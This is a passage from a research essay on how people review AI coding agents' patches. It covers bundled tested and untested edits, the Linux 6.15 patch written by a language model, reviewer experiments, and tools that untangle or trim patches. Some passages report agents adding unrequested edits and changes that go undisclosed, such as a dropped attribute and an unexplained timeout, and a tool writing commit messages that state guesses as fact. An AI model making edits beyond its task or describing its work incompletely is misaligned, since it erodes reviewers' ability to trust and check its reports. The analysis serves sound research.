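The results for people may not carry over to models, which do not get bored after 20 minutes and can be run separately on every commit. Separate runs would give each line more attention but use more computation, so a fair experiment would allow the same total computation for the split and mixed versions. It would also have to let the model see the rest of the change while reviewing each part, because splitting could otherwise hide faults that arise only when two edits interact.

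Counting comments would also not show whether reviewers do better on split changes. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor problems but no larger number of serious ones. If an AI reviewer wrote more comments on split changes, someone would still have to check whether the extra comments identified real defects.

### Splitting by purpose or by evidence

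Even if splitting changes doesn't help reviewers find more defects, separate pull requests let them accept one change and reject another. Tao and Kim describe reviewers on the Xerces and Eclipse projects who rejected patches and told contributors to remove unrelated changes. In the shop example, the loop correction (edit A) could go live immediately while the reviewer asked why the agent had raised the timeout to 60 seconds (edit C). Separate commits in a single pull request would make the edits easier to revert later, but the reviewer would usually still have to approve or reject them together.

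Someone would have to separate the right edits first, and these studies all split changes by purpose or by how the code fits together. ClusterChanges keeps all the edits within one method together, because reviewers usually read a method as a whole. It would not split the shop commit, since all three edits are in `list_orders`.

Tao and Kim's results suggest that a reviewer would have been more likely to notice and understand the timeout if the agent had submitted it separately. The reviewer would also have seen that no test came with it. Neither experiment tested whether that would make people more skeptical, because neither compared a guess submitted alone with the same guess submitted alongside a well-tested fix.

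## Do reviewers extend trust from checked edits to unchecked ones?

No published experiment seems to test this directly. Reviewers do rely on things other than the code, especially the author's record, and in a well-known Linux case an unchecked edit got through that way. But the closest experiments found no clear sign that tests or earlier comments make people miss more bugs. Some extra trust would also be reasonable, because an agent that got one edit right is slightly more likely to have got the next one right.

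### The Linux 6.15 patch

In a June 2025 talk, the kernel developer Sasha Levin described a patch credited to him in Linux 6.15. A language model had written all of it, including the description. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, and that he presented it as a good example of the small, well-defined tasks that models handle well.

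The patch changed how the kernel's tracing code sets up a hash table, a structure for looking up items quickly. The old code built the table by hand with 128 slots. The new code used the kernel's standard hash table interface, which takes the size as an exponent of two, so the model correctly replaced 128 with 7. The model also removed a calculation that the new interface made unnecessary.

The model also dropped `__read_mostly` from the end of the old line. This performance hint places data that the kernel often reads but rarely changes in a separate section of memory. The standard interface has a version that keeps the hint, but the model used the version without it, and the description didn't mention the loss. A reader of Corbet's article noticed it on the day the article appeared.

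The maintainer who had accepted the patch learned from the same article that a model had written it. Posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, a comment below the article, the maintainer said they missed the removal because "I thought Sasha had written it". Levin would not have dropped the attribute lightly without saying so. The removal was probably acceptable, since the table is used only for trace output, where speed is not critical. But nevets thought the removal should have been a separate patch, as the kernel's contributor guide asks. In another comment, nevets wrote that they would have taken a "deeper look" and caught the bug if they had known a model had written the patch.

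Others thought the slip was trivial. One commenter pointed out that the hint makes little difference for a large table, and that removing it might even be an improvement because newer guidance reserves it for small, tightly packed data. The commenter added that a person could have made the same mistake, but would have been less likely to. Levin replied that developers had been submitting patches generated by tools for over a decade. nevets answered that those patches normally name the tool, and called the missing attribute a "red herring" because the real issue was transparency.

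The patch bundled tested and untested changes, since ordinary tests of the new table would not have checked a performance hint. Nothing in the discussion suggests that the tested part made the maintainer trust the untested part. The maintainer trusted Levin's habits and assumed that the description would include anything worth mentioning. The case shows that an author's reputation can lead a reviewer to accept an unchecked edit, but it doesn't show that a verified edit in the same patch can have that effect.

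It is also only weak evidence that disclosure would have helped. Levin knew that a model had written the patch, and he had written the hash table interface it used himself, yet he also missed the dropped hint. He said he had felt comfortable submitting the patch because he knew the interface.

### What reviewers say they do

It is normal for reviewers to rely on a colleague's record. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a study of how developers expect review to change, notes that trust in code review has traditionally rested on personal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. For pull requests by people, 77.9% said the author's track record affected their initial trust. Trusting the author's reasoning was one of the methods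 that 52.6% said they used to verify complicated logic.

Far fewer (15.0%) said they would trust AI output on complicated logic if the tests passed. The two options are worded differently, so 52.6% and 15.0% are only roughly comparable. But the 15.0% is interesting by itself, because a reviewer who accepted the shop commit's longer timeout (edit C) along with its tested loop correction (edit A) would be doing something close to trusting code because tests passed.

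The survey also asked what people do when part of a change is probably correct but they don't have time to verify it.

| Usual response | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Request targeted evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

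If people behave as they say, a good fix rarely gets a doubtful edit accepted along with it, particularly when the author is an AI. But the survey respondents were told that part of the change was uncertain. In the Linux case, the maintainer didn't notice the removal, so never considered whether it was uncertain. The survey can show how reviewers treat a guess they have recognized, but trust in the checked edits may make them less likely to look for guesses in the first place.

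People may also misjudge what influences them. In an experiment on file order, described below, more than 70% of participants said that a bug's position in the list had not affected whether they found it, but position made a large difference for one of the two bugs.

### Do tests make reviewers less careful?

If a verified edit makes reviewers less careful, the tests that come with it might do the same. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) came close to testing this in *Test-Driven Code Review*, although their question was whether reviewers should read the tests before the program code. They planted bugs and maintainability problems in two changes to JPacman, the Java game that di Biase and colleagues also used. Ninety-two people reviewed one or both changes. For each review, the researchers randomly assigned the person to see the tests first, the program code first or only the program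 code.

| Average share found | Tests first | Program code first | Program code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the program code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in the program code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who saw no tests found 28% of the bugs in the program code, no more than reviewers who saw tests. This suggests that test code alone does not strongly reassure reviewers, though the experiment had only about 60 reviews in each condition and could have missed a small effect. A record of a test failing on the old version and passing on the new one might be more persuasive, but reviewers were not shown one.

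The drop in maintainability problems found, from 21% to 8%, is statistically significant and more worrying. These problems included wrong documentation and functions that did more than they should, which resemble the unrequested code that agents add. Trust could explain the drop, but limited attention seems more likely. The same reviewers found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, so they appear to have spent their effort on whatever came first.

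Reviewers' own explanations give slightly more evidence that trust carries over from checked edits to unchecked ones. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, developers reviewed a change that came with tests and then explained why they had missed a planted bug. One of the main reasons was that they assumed the tests covered all the corner cases. This is the clearest description of trust transfer in any of these studies, since participants relied on the tests for behavior the tests did not check. But the paper doesn't report how many participants gave this reason. Every participant's change also came with tests, so we can't tell whether they would have found the bug without them.

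### Do earlier comments draw attention away?

That 2020 experiment mainly tested whether an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug makes people overlook others. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the paired bugs, and the researchers recorded who found the other two.

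In the first change, the comment was about a missing value that could crash the program, a risk that reviewers often ignore. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers normally check anyway, and it made no significant difference. Of the 22 developers who saw it, 10 found the matching bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who did not.

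Developers who saw a comment found the unrelated bug slightly less often in both changes. In the first change, they found it in 14 of 21 reviews, compared with 14 of 17 without a comment. In the second, they found it in 13 of 22, compared with 16 of 25. Neither difference is significant, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers.

By a rough calculation that combines both changes, 63% of developers who saw a comment about another bug found the unrelated bug, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. The true effect could be anything from a decrease of 28 percentage points to an increase of 11. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to bundling, because a comment about a bug warns reviewers, while a passing test reassures them. A warning could make reviewers more careful with the rest of a change even if reassurance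 makes them less careful.

### Distraction and fatigue

A reviewer who overlooks the timeout in the shop commit may have paid less attention to it rather than trusted it more. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) shows how much attention can vary within a change. The researchers gave 106 participants a change to five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first file contained one bug and the last another. The researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

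One bug was a missing corner case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, and when it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program run on into the next case. When its file came first, 52% found it, and when it came last, 43% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

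Rahman and colleagues later overstated this result in *Does Order Matter?*, writing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The odds of finding the corner-case bug were actually 64% lower when it was in the last file, and position had no significant effect on finding the other bug. Across both bugs, people found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last. The link with position was much weaker in Rahman and colleagues' data from real projects, where the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose only from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the 30th.

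Fregnan and colleagues also tested whether finding one bug affected the chance of finding the other. Half of the people who found the corner case also found the missing `break`, compared with 44% of those who missed the corner case, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.888). If reviewers readily carried judgments from one part of a change to another, spotting a mistake should have made them more suspicious of the rest, but it had no visible effect. However, the two files were unconnected, and reviewers might draw stronger conclusions about edits within the same function.

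Fatigue can look even more like trust. In a comment on Corbet's article, a developer posting as wtarreau recalled going through about 6,000 patches in one weekend while maintaining an older version of the kernel. After a few hundred, wtarreau wrote, reviewers start to answer mechanically and may accept a patch only because it looks like one they accepted earlier. Such a reviewer extends approval from one change to another because of exhaustion, so a break would help more than better evidence.

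### Does AI authorship change the outcome?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. Reviewers with this bias may accept a model's guesses whether or not it also submits verified work. The largest experiment on the question, Singh and colleagues' *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), found no such effect from an authorship label alone. In the experiment, 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author.

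Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and it didn't alter the effect of complexity. So people seem to rely on suggestions when the code is hard to follow, no matter who made the suggestion. A large bundle could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't vary the number of separate edits.

Smaller experiments suggest that people are more cautious about code when told a machine wrote it. Rahman and colleagues' survey paper summarises two. In a 2020 experiment, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, although the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. In a 2024 laboratory study with 28 participants, telling people that a model had written the code led them to do more of some kinds of checking and perform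 better in some respects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that participants in the 2024 study could not reliably recognize machine-written code without help.

These results give some support to nevets's claim about a deeper look. They are less useful for bundles, because an AI label covers both the tested loop and the untested timeout, so it gives reviewers no reason to spend more time on the timeout. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label in a project where nearly every change carries one, and some companies are already close to that point.

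Reviews written by AI can influence people more than a label does. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews redirected developers' attention and led them to report more minor problems, but did not help them find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident. An agent's description of its own patch could steer attention in the same way. For example, a reviewer who reads "Fix missing last page of results" might go straight to the pagination loop.

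### Polite comments are not approval

Reviewers' tone doesn't reliably show how much they trust agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers' comments on them expressed less anger and disgust and were more often neutral or positive. The paper suggests that reviewers may check whether code works but not whether it duplicates something the project already has.

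GitHub, which hosts most of the pull requests in these studies, has a guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, that cites the study as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. The study measured the emotions expressed in comments, not how reviewers felt about approving the code. People may write more gently to an agent because there is nobody to be angry with, or because they expect less of it. Agents' comments also had a higher share of sadness, which doesn't suggest easy approval.

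The guide's practical advice is better founded, but it could encourage the mistake it is meant to prevent. GitHub tells reviewers to trace the most important path through the code and to require a test that fails on the old behavior for any nontrivial logic. In the shop commit, a reviewer would probably trace the loop and find that edit A comes with such a test. They could then consider both steps complete without examining the guard (edit B) or the timeout. The advice works for bundles only if reviewers ask for evidence for each edit.

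### When is some extra trust reasonable?

A verified edit is some evidence about the rest of a patch because it indicates how carefully the agent worked. Suppose half of an agent's runs are careful and half are careless. In careful runs, edit A passes its check 95% of the time and edit B is right 90% of the time. In careless runs, the figures are 70% and 50%. Before a reviewer sees any results, the chance that B is right is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%.

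Now edit A passes. The reviewer can update in three steps:

1. The chance that A passes in any run is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825.
2. The chance that this run was careful is therefore 0.475 ÷ 0.825, or about 0.58.
3. The chance that B is right is 0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.50, or about 0.73.

So a passing check on A should raise confidence in B from 70% to about 73%. That justifies being a little more willing to accept B, but treating it as nearly certain would be a serious mistake. A failed check would be more informative, lowering the chance that the run was careful to 14% and the chance that B is right to about 56%.

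The gain is small because careless runs usually pass too. If they passed only 10% of the time, success on A would raise confidence in B to 86%. Confidence could never exceed 90%, since even careful runs get B wrong one time in ten. In practice, the gain may be smaller than three points, because agents often rerun the tests and revise their code until everything passes. Careless runs may then pass about as often as careful ones, in which case passing is not evidence of care and confidence in B should stay at 70%.

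This calculation assumes that the agent's general care is the only link between the two edits. Sometimes two edits also depend on the same belief about the code. Suppose the agent had corrected the same error in a second function, `list_invoices`, without testing it. The test of `list_orders` would be good evidence for the untested correction if both functions number their pages the same way. It is much weaker evidence for the timeout, because where a loop should stop has almost nothing to do with how long a remote service takes to answer.

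An author's reputation can justify more trust than a single passing test because it reflects many earlier changes, so the maintainer's inference about Levin was sensible. It failed because that reputation was based on code Levin had written, and the model's habits were different. Another commenter on Corbet's article, excors, argued that this is a general problem. Reviewers learn over many years which mistakes well-meaning people make, but models make other kinds, such as calling a nonexistent function in code that otherwise looks professional. A cue that works well for people, such as tidy documentation, may therefore be a less reliable guide to an agent's unchecked edits.

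How confident a reviewer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At 70% confidence, accepting edit B is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a wrong edit is less than 2.3 times the benefit of a right one. At 73%, the limit rises to 2.7. The verified fix would change the decision only for edits whose ratio of harm to benefit is between 2.3 and 2.7, which should exclude most edits.

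### An experiment that could separate trust from distraction

Di Biase and colleagues compared split changes with mixed ones, but that comparison can't isolate trust, because splitting also changes how much code a reviewer sees at once. A better experiment would show each reviewer the same faulty, unchecked edit either alone, beside a verified fix, or beside unrelated edits of the same size as the fix. The researchers would then count how many reviewers in each group object to it. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

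| Explanation | Alone | Beside unrelated edits | Beside a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction only | 60% object | 45% | 45% |
| Trust only | 60% object | 60% | 45% |
| Both | 60% object | 50% | 35% |

Comparing the first two settings measures distraction, and comparing the last two measures trust. The second comparison has a weakness, because a bug fix may hold a reviewer's attention more than unrelated edits do. A fourth group could solve this by seeing the same fix and test with no record that anyone had run the test, so that only the evidence for the fix would differ.

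Every version should name the same author, so that reputation can't affect the comparison, and the position of the faulty edit should vary at random. Reviewers should accept or reject each edit separately. Otherwise, some will approve a timeout they distrust to avoid delaying a good fix. The experiment should also include correct unchecked edits, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every fault without showing good judgment.

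After the review, the researchers could point out the faulty edit to reviewers who had not objected to it and ask again. Those who now object had probably overlooked it, while those who still accept it had either trusted it or failed to see what was wrong. Asking reviewers to give their confidence as a percentage would help show whether their trust was excessive. If the edits came from real agent runs, the researchers could compare that confidence with how often an unchecked edit is right when a verified one accompanies it. In the example above, a rise of three points would be justified, but not a rise of 20.

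The experiment would need more participants than most of those described here, but not an impractical number. If half of reviewers object to the faulty edit when it appears beside unrelated edits, detecting a fall to 30% when it appears beside a verified fix would take about 95 people per group. That is roughly 380 across all four groups, about as many as took part in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Detecting a fall to 40% would take nearly 400 people per group, unless each person reviewed several changes.

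## Can a mixed patch be split or trimmed after it is written?

Tools can split a finished patch into smaller commits that all run, but even the best agent in one benchmark only partly matched how developers had divided the same changes. Split histories, combined with `git bisect` results, helped some models repair bugs later. Most of the tools group edits by purpose, so a guess can still share a commit with a tested fix. A few tools use tests to check each edit, but they delete edits the tests don't support, which sometimes breaks a working patch.

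### How untangling works

An untangling tool rearranges a finished patch into several commits without changing the final code. The work has four steps, although many tools stop after the third:

1. Divide the patch into units, usually hunks or single statements.
2. Look for links between the units. Two edits may depend on each other, as when one defines a function and the other calls it, or they may seem to serve the same purpose.
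3. Group the linked units, so that each group can become a commit.
4. Order the groups so that no commit relies on code that a later one adds.

Suppose the agent in the shop example had also renamed a function in the reporting code and updated the three places that call it. These four edits depend on one another but not on `list_orders`, so almost any tool would put them in a separate commit. The edits inside `list_orders` are harder to separate because the guard (edit B) controls whether the loop runs, and the loop (edit A) makes the requests that the timeout (edit C) limits.

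Early tools, such as Microsoft's ClusterChanges, relied mostly on the structure of the code. Herzig and Zeller combined votes from several hand-written rules on whether two edits belonged together. ChangeBeadsThreader (2020) let developers correct an automatic split by merging or dividing its groups. Flexeme (2020) and several later tools turned the patch into a graph, with a point for each statement and a line for each dependency, and looked for clusters of closely connected points.

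### Grouping edits by inferred purpose

Dependencies between edits can cause a tool to group them incorrectly. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commit in the open-source project shadow-maint. One edit changed a variable's type to stop a compiler warning, and the other corrected the name of a function. A graph-based tool would group the two edits because they involve the same variable, even though they fix unrelated problems.

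Newer tools therefore use language models to work out why someone made each edit. ColaUntangle, the tool in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), combines dependencies in the code with less explicit connections. Atomizer goes further and makes purpose the main basis for grouping:

1. It collects changed statements that depend on one another into units, along with the unchanged lines needed to understand them.
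2. For each unit, a model describes what changed, how that affects the program and why the developer probably did it. The model then picks a category, such as bug fix, refactoring or test, and writes a one-line summary.
3. The model adds each unit to a group with the same category and a similar purpose, or starts a new group.
4. A second pass looks for units that don't fit their group and sends them back for regrouping, for up to three rounds.

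Zhu and colleagues tested Atomizer on tangled C# commits, each made by merging two or three real commits. It put 57% of the changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for the best graph-based tool. On the most complex commits, the gap was wider, at 57.6% to 41.4%. Without the second pass, Atomizer's overall accuracy fell to 51.2%.

Atomizer could make the evidence in the shop commit harder to see. A unit can only join a group of the same category, and the model would probably label edit A a bug fix and its new test a test, which would put them in different commits. Edits B and C also look like bug fixes, and C appears to have much the same purpose as A. Atomizer could therefore put all three edits in one commit and the test, which supports only A, in another.

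### Agreement with developers' own commits

*AtomicCommitBench* measures how well agents recover the commits that developers made. Its 800 episodes come from ten Python projects, and each is a run of two to eight consecutive commits by one author. The researchers combined each run into a single patch, with a median of 12 hunks across six files. The agents saw this patch and the code it applied to, but not the project's history, and had to assign every hunk to a commit.

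The main score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same items. It counts the pairs of hunks that both groupings keep together and corrects for the number expected by chance:

index = (pairs together in both − expected) ÷ (average pairs together − expected)

"Average pairs together" is the mean of the two groupings' own counts. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

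Suppose a developer committed hunks 1 to 3 as a bug fix and hunks 4 to 6 as a refactoring. An agent makes one mistake and puts hunk 3, the test for the fix, with the refactoring.

- Six hunks form 15 pairs. The developer kept six pairs together and the agent kept seven, so the average is 6.5.
- Both kept four pairs together: hunks 1 and 2, and the three pairs among hunks 4, 5 and 6.
- By chance, we would expect 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 such pairs.
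- The index is (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

A single error lowers the score less in a larger patch. If 12 hunks came from three commits of equal size and an agent merged two of them, it would score 0.52.

Scores on the benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.46 across all methods except random grouping. GPT-5.4 scored 0.46, GLM-5 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 0.31 and Kimi K2.5 0.29. Making one commit per file scored 0.34, which beat two of the four agents. Kimi K2.5 left hunks out or made similar mistakes in 250 of the 800 episodes, compared with two for GPT-5.4. None of these models is current, so today's agents may do better.

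Developers can reasonably divide the same patch in different ways, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad split. The splits by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 scored 0.59 when compared with each other, higher than either model's splits scored against the developers' splits.

A second measure does not depend on the developers' choices. The researchers undid each proposed commit by itself and reran the tests that the patch had modified. If the commits are self-contained, undoing one should break tests that undoing the others does not. On the 151 episodes where this was possible, 91.7% of the tests that failed did so for exactly one of GPT-5.4's commits, compared with 92.2% for the developers' commits. By this measure, GPT-5.4's commits were about as self-contained as the developers'.

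The agents repeatedly made two errors. In same-file lumping, an agent puts unrelated edits in one commit because they are in the same file. In support-hunk drift, an agent attaches a test or helper function to the nearest edit instead of the change it supports, as in the six-hunk example. Drift is more serious for anyone looking for evidence, because it separates a fix from its test. Giving the agents a list of the hunks' dependencies and likely roles raised MiniMax's score to 0.38 and Kimi's to 0.34, but made no clear difference to the scores of the two stronger agents.

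### Artificial tangles are easier to split

Researchers often test untangling tools on patches they have mixed artificially, because they then know the correct split. *AtomicCommitBench* shows that these patches can be much easier to untangle than real ones. The researchers built artificial patches from commits in different episodes and ran a simple tool that groups hunks with similar words and file paths. The tool scored 0.33 higher on the artificial patches than on the real ones, even though it was given the correct number of commits for both.

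Commits from different episodes usually involve different files and names, so their vocabulary distinguishes them. But one developer's commits over two days often touch the same files and share helper functions, and an agent's patch from a single session is probably more like those.

Atomizer's 57% score might therefore be too high for real work. However, it scored 61.6% and 64.7% on two sets of real C# and Java commits that experts had labeled. Those sets were small and came from research on hidden dependencies, so it is still unclear how well the tool would handle agents' patches.

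### Edits that cannot be separated

A split that makes sense to a reader can still produce commits that don't run. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a patch switches a program's default storage system and also changes a logging level. The switch takes two edits: one replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list of available systems, and the other makes `sqlite` the default. The program looks up the default in the list as soon as it loads, so a commit with only one of these two edits won't run.

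If the edit to the list comes first, the default is still `local`, which is no longer in the list. If the edit to the default comes first, the program looks for `sqlite`, which isn't in the list yet. The program crashes either way, so the two edits have to go in the same commit, but the logging change can go in a separate one.

A developer could have avoided the problem by adding `sqlite` to the list, then changing the default, then removing `local`, in three commits that all run. A tool that treats the replacement in the list as one unit can't split the change this way.

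Jiang and colleagues built RucTangle to find such conflicts by running the code:

1. An agent groups the edits by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each commit. It can divide an edit that serves several purposes.
2. RucTangle checks that the plan includes every edit exactly once. It then applies the commits one at a time and checks after each that the testing program can find and load the project's tests.
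3. If a version fails this check, RucTangle tries a different order. If that doesn't work, an agent gets the error message and up to two chances to revise the plan. As a last resort, RucTangle merges neighboring commits until the code runs.
4. If the patch caused a regression, RucTangle uses `git bisect` to find the commit that probably introduced it.

All 131 histories that RucTangle produced ran at every commit. Four other methods, including Atomizer and a simple split by file, managed this for between 62.6% and 79.4% of their histories. RucTangle's result follows largely from step 3, because a history merged back into one commit will always run if the finished patch does, although RucTangle merged everything back only once.

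The comparison mainly shows the value of checking, since the other methods never ran the code. The test results are better evidence of good grouping, because RucTangle did not use them to choose its groups. On average, 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had failed temporarily after at least one of its commits, compared with 16.4% to 32.4% for the other methods.

### Do split histories help agents repair bugs?

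To test whether the commits were useful, Jiang and colleagues gave six models patches that had caused regressions and asked them to repair the code. The models worked either without a history or with RucTangle's commits and the result of the bisect search. A repair counted as successful if it fixed all the failing tests and broke no others.

| Repair model | No history | RucTangle's history and bisect result |
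|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

Four models improved, one did not change and one did slightly worse. The first two results are the most reliable because those models made three attempts at each of 453 patches. The others made only one attempt at each of 150, so GPT-6-Luna's drop of two patches and Qwen3.7-Flash's gain of five could each be due to chance.

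All six models fixed the original failures more often with the history, but five of them also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but caused new failures in 43.3%, up from 34.0%. Some models may have broken more tests because they gave up less often, since an agent that doesn't change the code can't break anything. That explains little of GPT-6-Luna's increase, because it already changed the code in 96% of attempts without the history.

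The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting, because the models also received the bisect result, which pointed them to a likely culprit. When Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron received Atomizer's commits without a bisect result, their success rates rose by 1.9 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 5.2 when they received RucTangle's commits and the bisect result. The bisect result, better commits or both could account for the difference. A fair test would give the models RucTangle's commits with and without the bisect result.

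Jiang and colleagues also halved the length of 150 histories by merging random neighboring commits. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%, which suggests that smaller commits help. But merging also made the bisect result less precise, so this test can't separate the two explanations either. Being able to bisect is still a benefit of splitting, since bisecting needs a history with several versions that run.

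### When the commit message is a guess

A tool that splits a finished patch creates new commits after the work is done, so it has to infer the reasons for the changes when it writes the commit messages. In one of the repair tasks, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to the end of a program's help text, and eight tests failed. RucTangle isolated the deletion in a commit, but in the message it wrongly described the line breaks as "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks."

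Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but each time it went back to the commit message and considered changing the tests instead. It ran out of steps without editing anything. On a second attempt, its reasoning was similarly uncertain, but it restored the code, which fixed all eight tests. Nemotron fixed them in all three attempts with the commit history and in none without it, so the commits were still useful overall.

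In another task, the message helped Qwen3-Coder-Next fix a bug in which a misplaced call cleared part of an XML document before the program had read it. Without the history, the model deleted the call in one attempt and broke three other tests. When it had the history, it learned from the message why the call was there and moved it to a later line, which fixed the bug without breaking anything.

An untangling tool might give the shop's timeout its own commit, with the message "Increase timeout so slow pages load fully". The edit would then be easier to revert, but the message would state the agent's guess as fact. A later developer might hesitate to undo the edit, even though the agent never saw a slow page.

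### Removing or repairing refactorings

Tian and colleagues' tool, RefUntangle, changes the final code of agents' Java patches. RefactoringMiner first lists the refactorings in a patch. A language model then judges whether each is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. RefUntangle keeps refactorings that are both, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and removes the rest. The model then writes a new version of the patch.

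One patch for the data library Gson contained a correct repair, but the agent had also overwritten the top of the file with code from an unrelated test. The patch did not compile. RefUntangle removed the stray code and kept the repair, and the new version passed every test.

Averaged over two models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33% when Tian and colleagues tried to improve them, and 2.79% went on to pass all the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the compilation rate to 47.0% and solved 16 more issues, while DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it to 29.6% and solved six. Each model also broke compilation for six patches that had compiled before.

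Tian and colleagues left out patches that had already solved their issue, so the results don't show how often RefUntangle would damage working code. A developer often won't know which patches those are. The experiment also didn't test a model that tried to repair the patch without judging its refactorings, so some of the improvement may have come from giving a capable model a second attempt.

RefUntangle would leave the shop commit unchanged because none of the commit's edits is a refactoring. Even where it applies, it uses a model to judge from the code what is necessary and safe. This adds another opinion about the edit, but no test result that would have been different if the edit were wrong.

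### Do any tools sort edits by evidence?

Some tools use test results to judge parts of a patch. An early example is BugBuilder, from *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021). It sets aside the refactorings in a developer's bug fix, then tests every combination of the remaining changes to find the ones that repair the bug, so it is practical only for small patches.

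The tool in *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of the agent's work to save time. It groups edits by when the agent made them, starting a new group after each test run. It tries removing a whole group and keeps the removal if the tests still pass, then does the same for files and finally for single edits. In one Linux kernel patch, it reduced 21 changed lines to the three that the fix needed.

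TRIM shortened patches from four agents by 17.9% to 32.9% on a benchmark of kernel vulnerabilities. The share of patches that stopped the crash and matched the developer's fix, according to a language model, changed by at most about one percentage point. Mathai and colleagues also asked an agent running Gemini 3 Flash to trim the patches itself. Depending on the setup, 3.8% to 44.9% of its attempts were unusable, for example because the bug came back or the patch got longer.

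The only test in these kernel tasks was a script that reproduces the crash, so TRIM would remove any edit that isn't needed to stop that crash, including a sensible precaution against a similar one.

Goel and colleagues measured this risk on SWE-bench Verified. Their tool removed a piece of code whenever the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests still passed without it. They then checked the trimmed patches against the benchmark's tests, which the tool had no access to, and against the behavior of the developer's fix. For comparison, they asked each model to justify every hunk in its patch and drop any it couldn't justify.

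| | Removal using tests | Model reviews its own patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded code removed | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Share of removed code that was unneeded | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Working patches that stopped working | 10.9% | 1.8% |

The test-based tool found nearly twice as much unneeded code, but over half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one in nine working patches. Most of these mistakes involved behavior that no available test covered. The two columns also describe different sets of patches, because the tool needed a test command it could rerun and worked on only 2,495 of them.

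Splitting a patch by when the agent made each edit would be simpler than testing every edit. This would work if the unneeded edits were mostly leftovers from abandoned attempts, as Mathai and colleagues argue. But Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while writing the fix, and under 4% while exploring or debugging. The two accounts may differ partly because code from an abandoned fix still counts as written during the fix. Even in Mathai and colleagues' results, though, removing whole groups of edits achieved only about a third to two-thirds of the total reduction. The rest of the unneeded code was mixed in with necessary edits, so someone would still have to test the edits separately.

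Like delta debugging, TRIM and Goel and colleagues' tool would probably reduce the shop commit to edit A and its test, deleting a possibly useful guard along with the risky timeout. A tool could instead use the same test runs to split the commit into three, one with A and its test and one each for B and C, marked as untested. None of the tools here does this. Splitting would avoid the main drawback of trimming, because a needed edit that the tests missed would still be in the patch.

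Such a tool would still have to keep dependent edits together, even when only one of them has a test. It would also have to rerun the tests on the first commit alone, because the agent's tests passed with all three edits in place.

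## Should tools make agents commit one change at a time?

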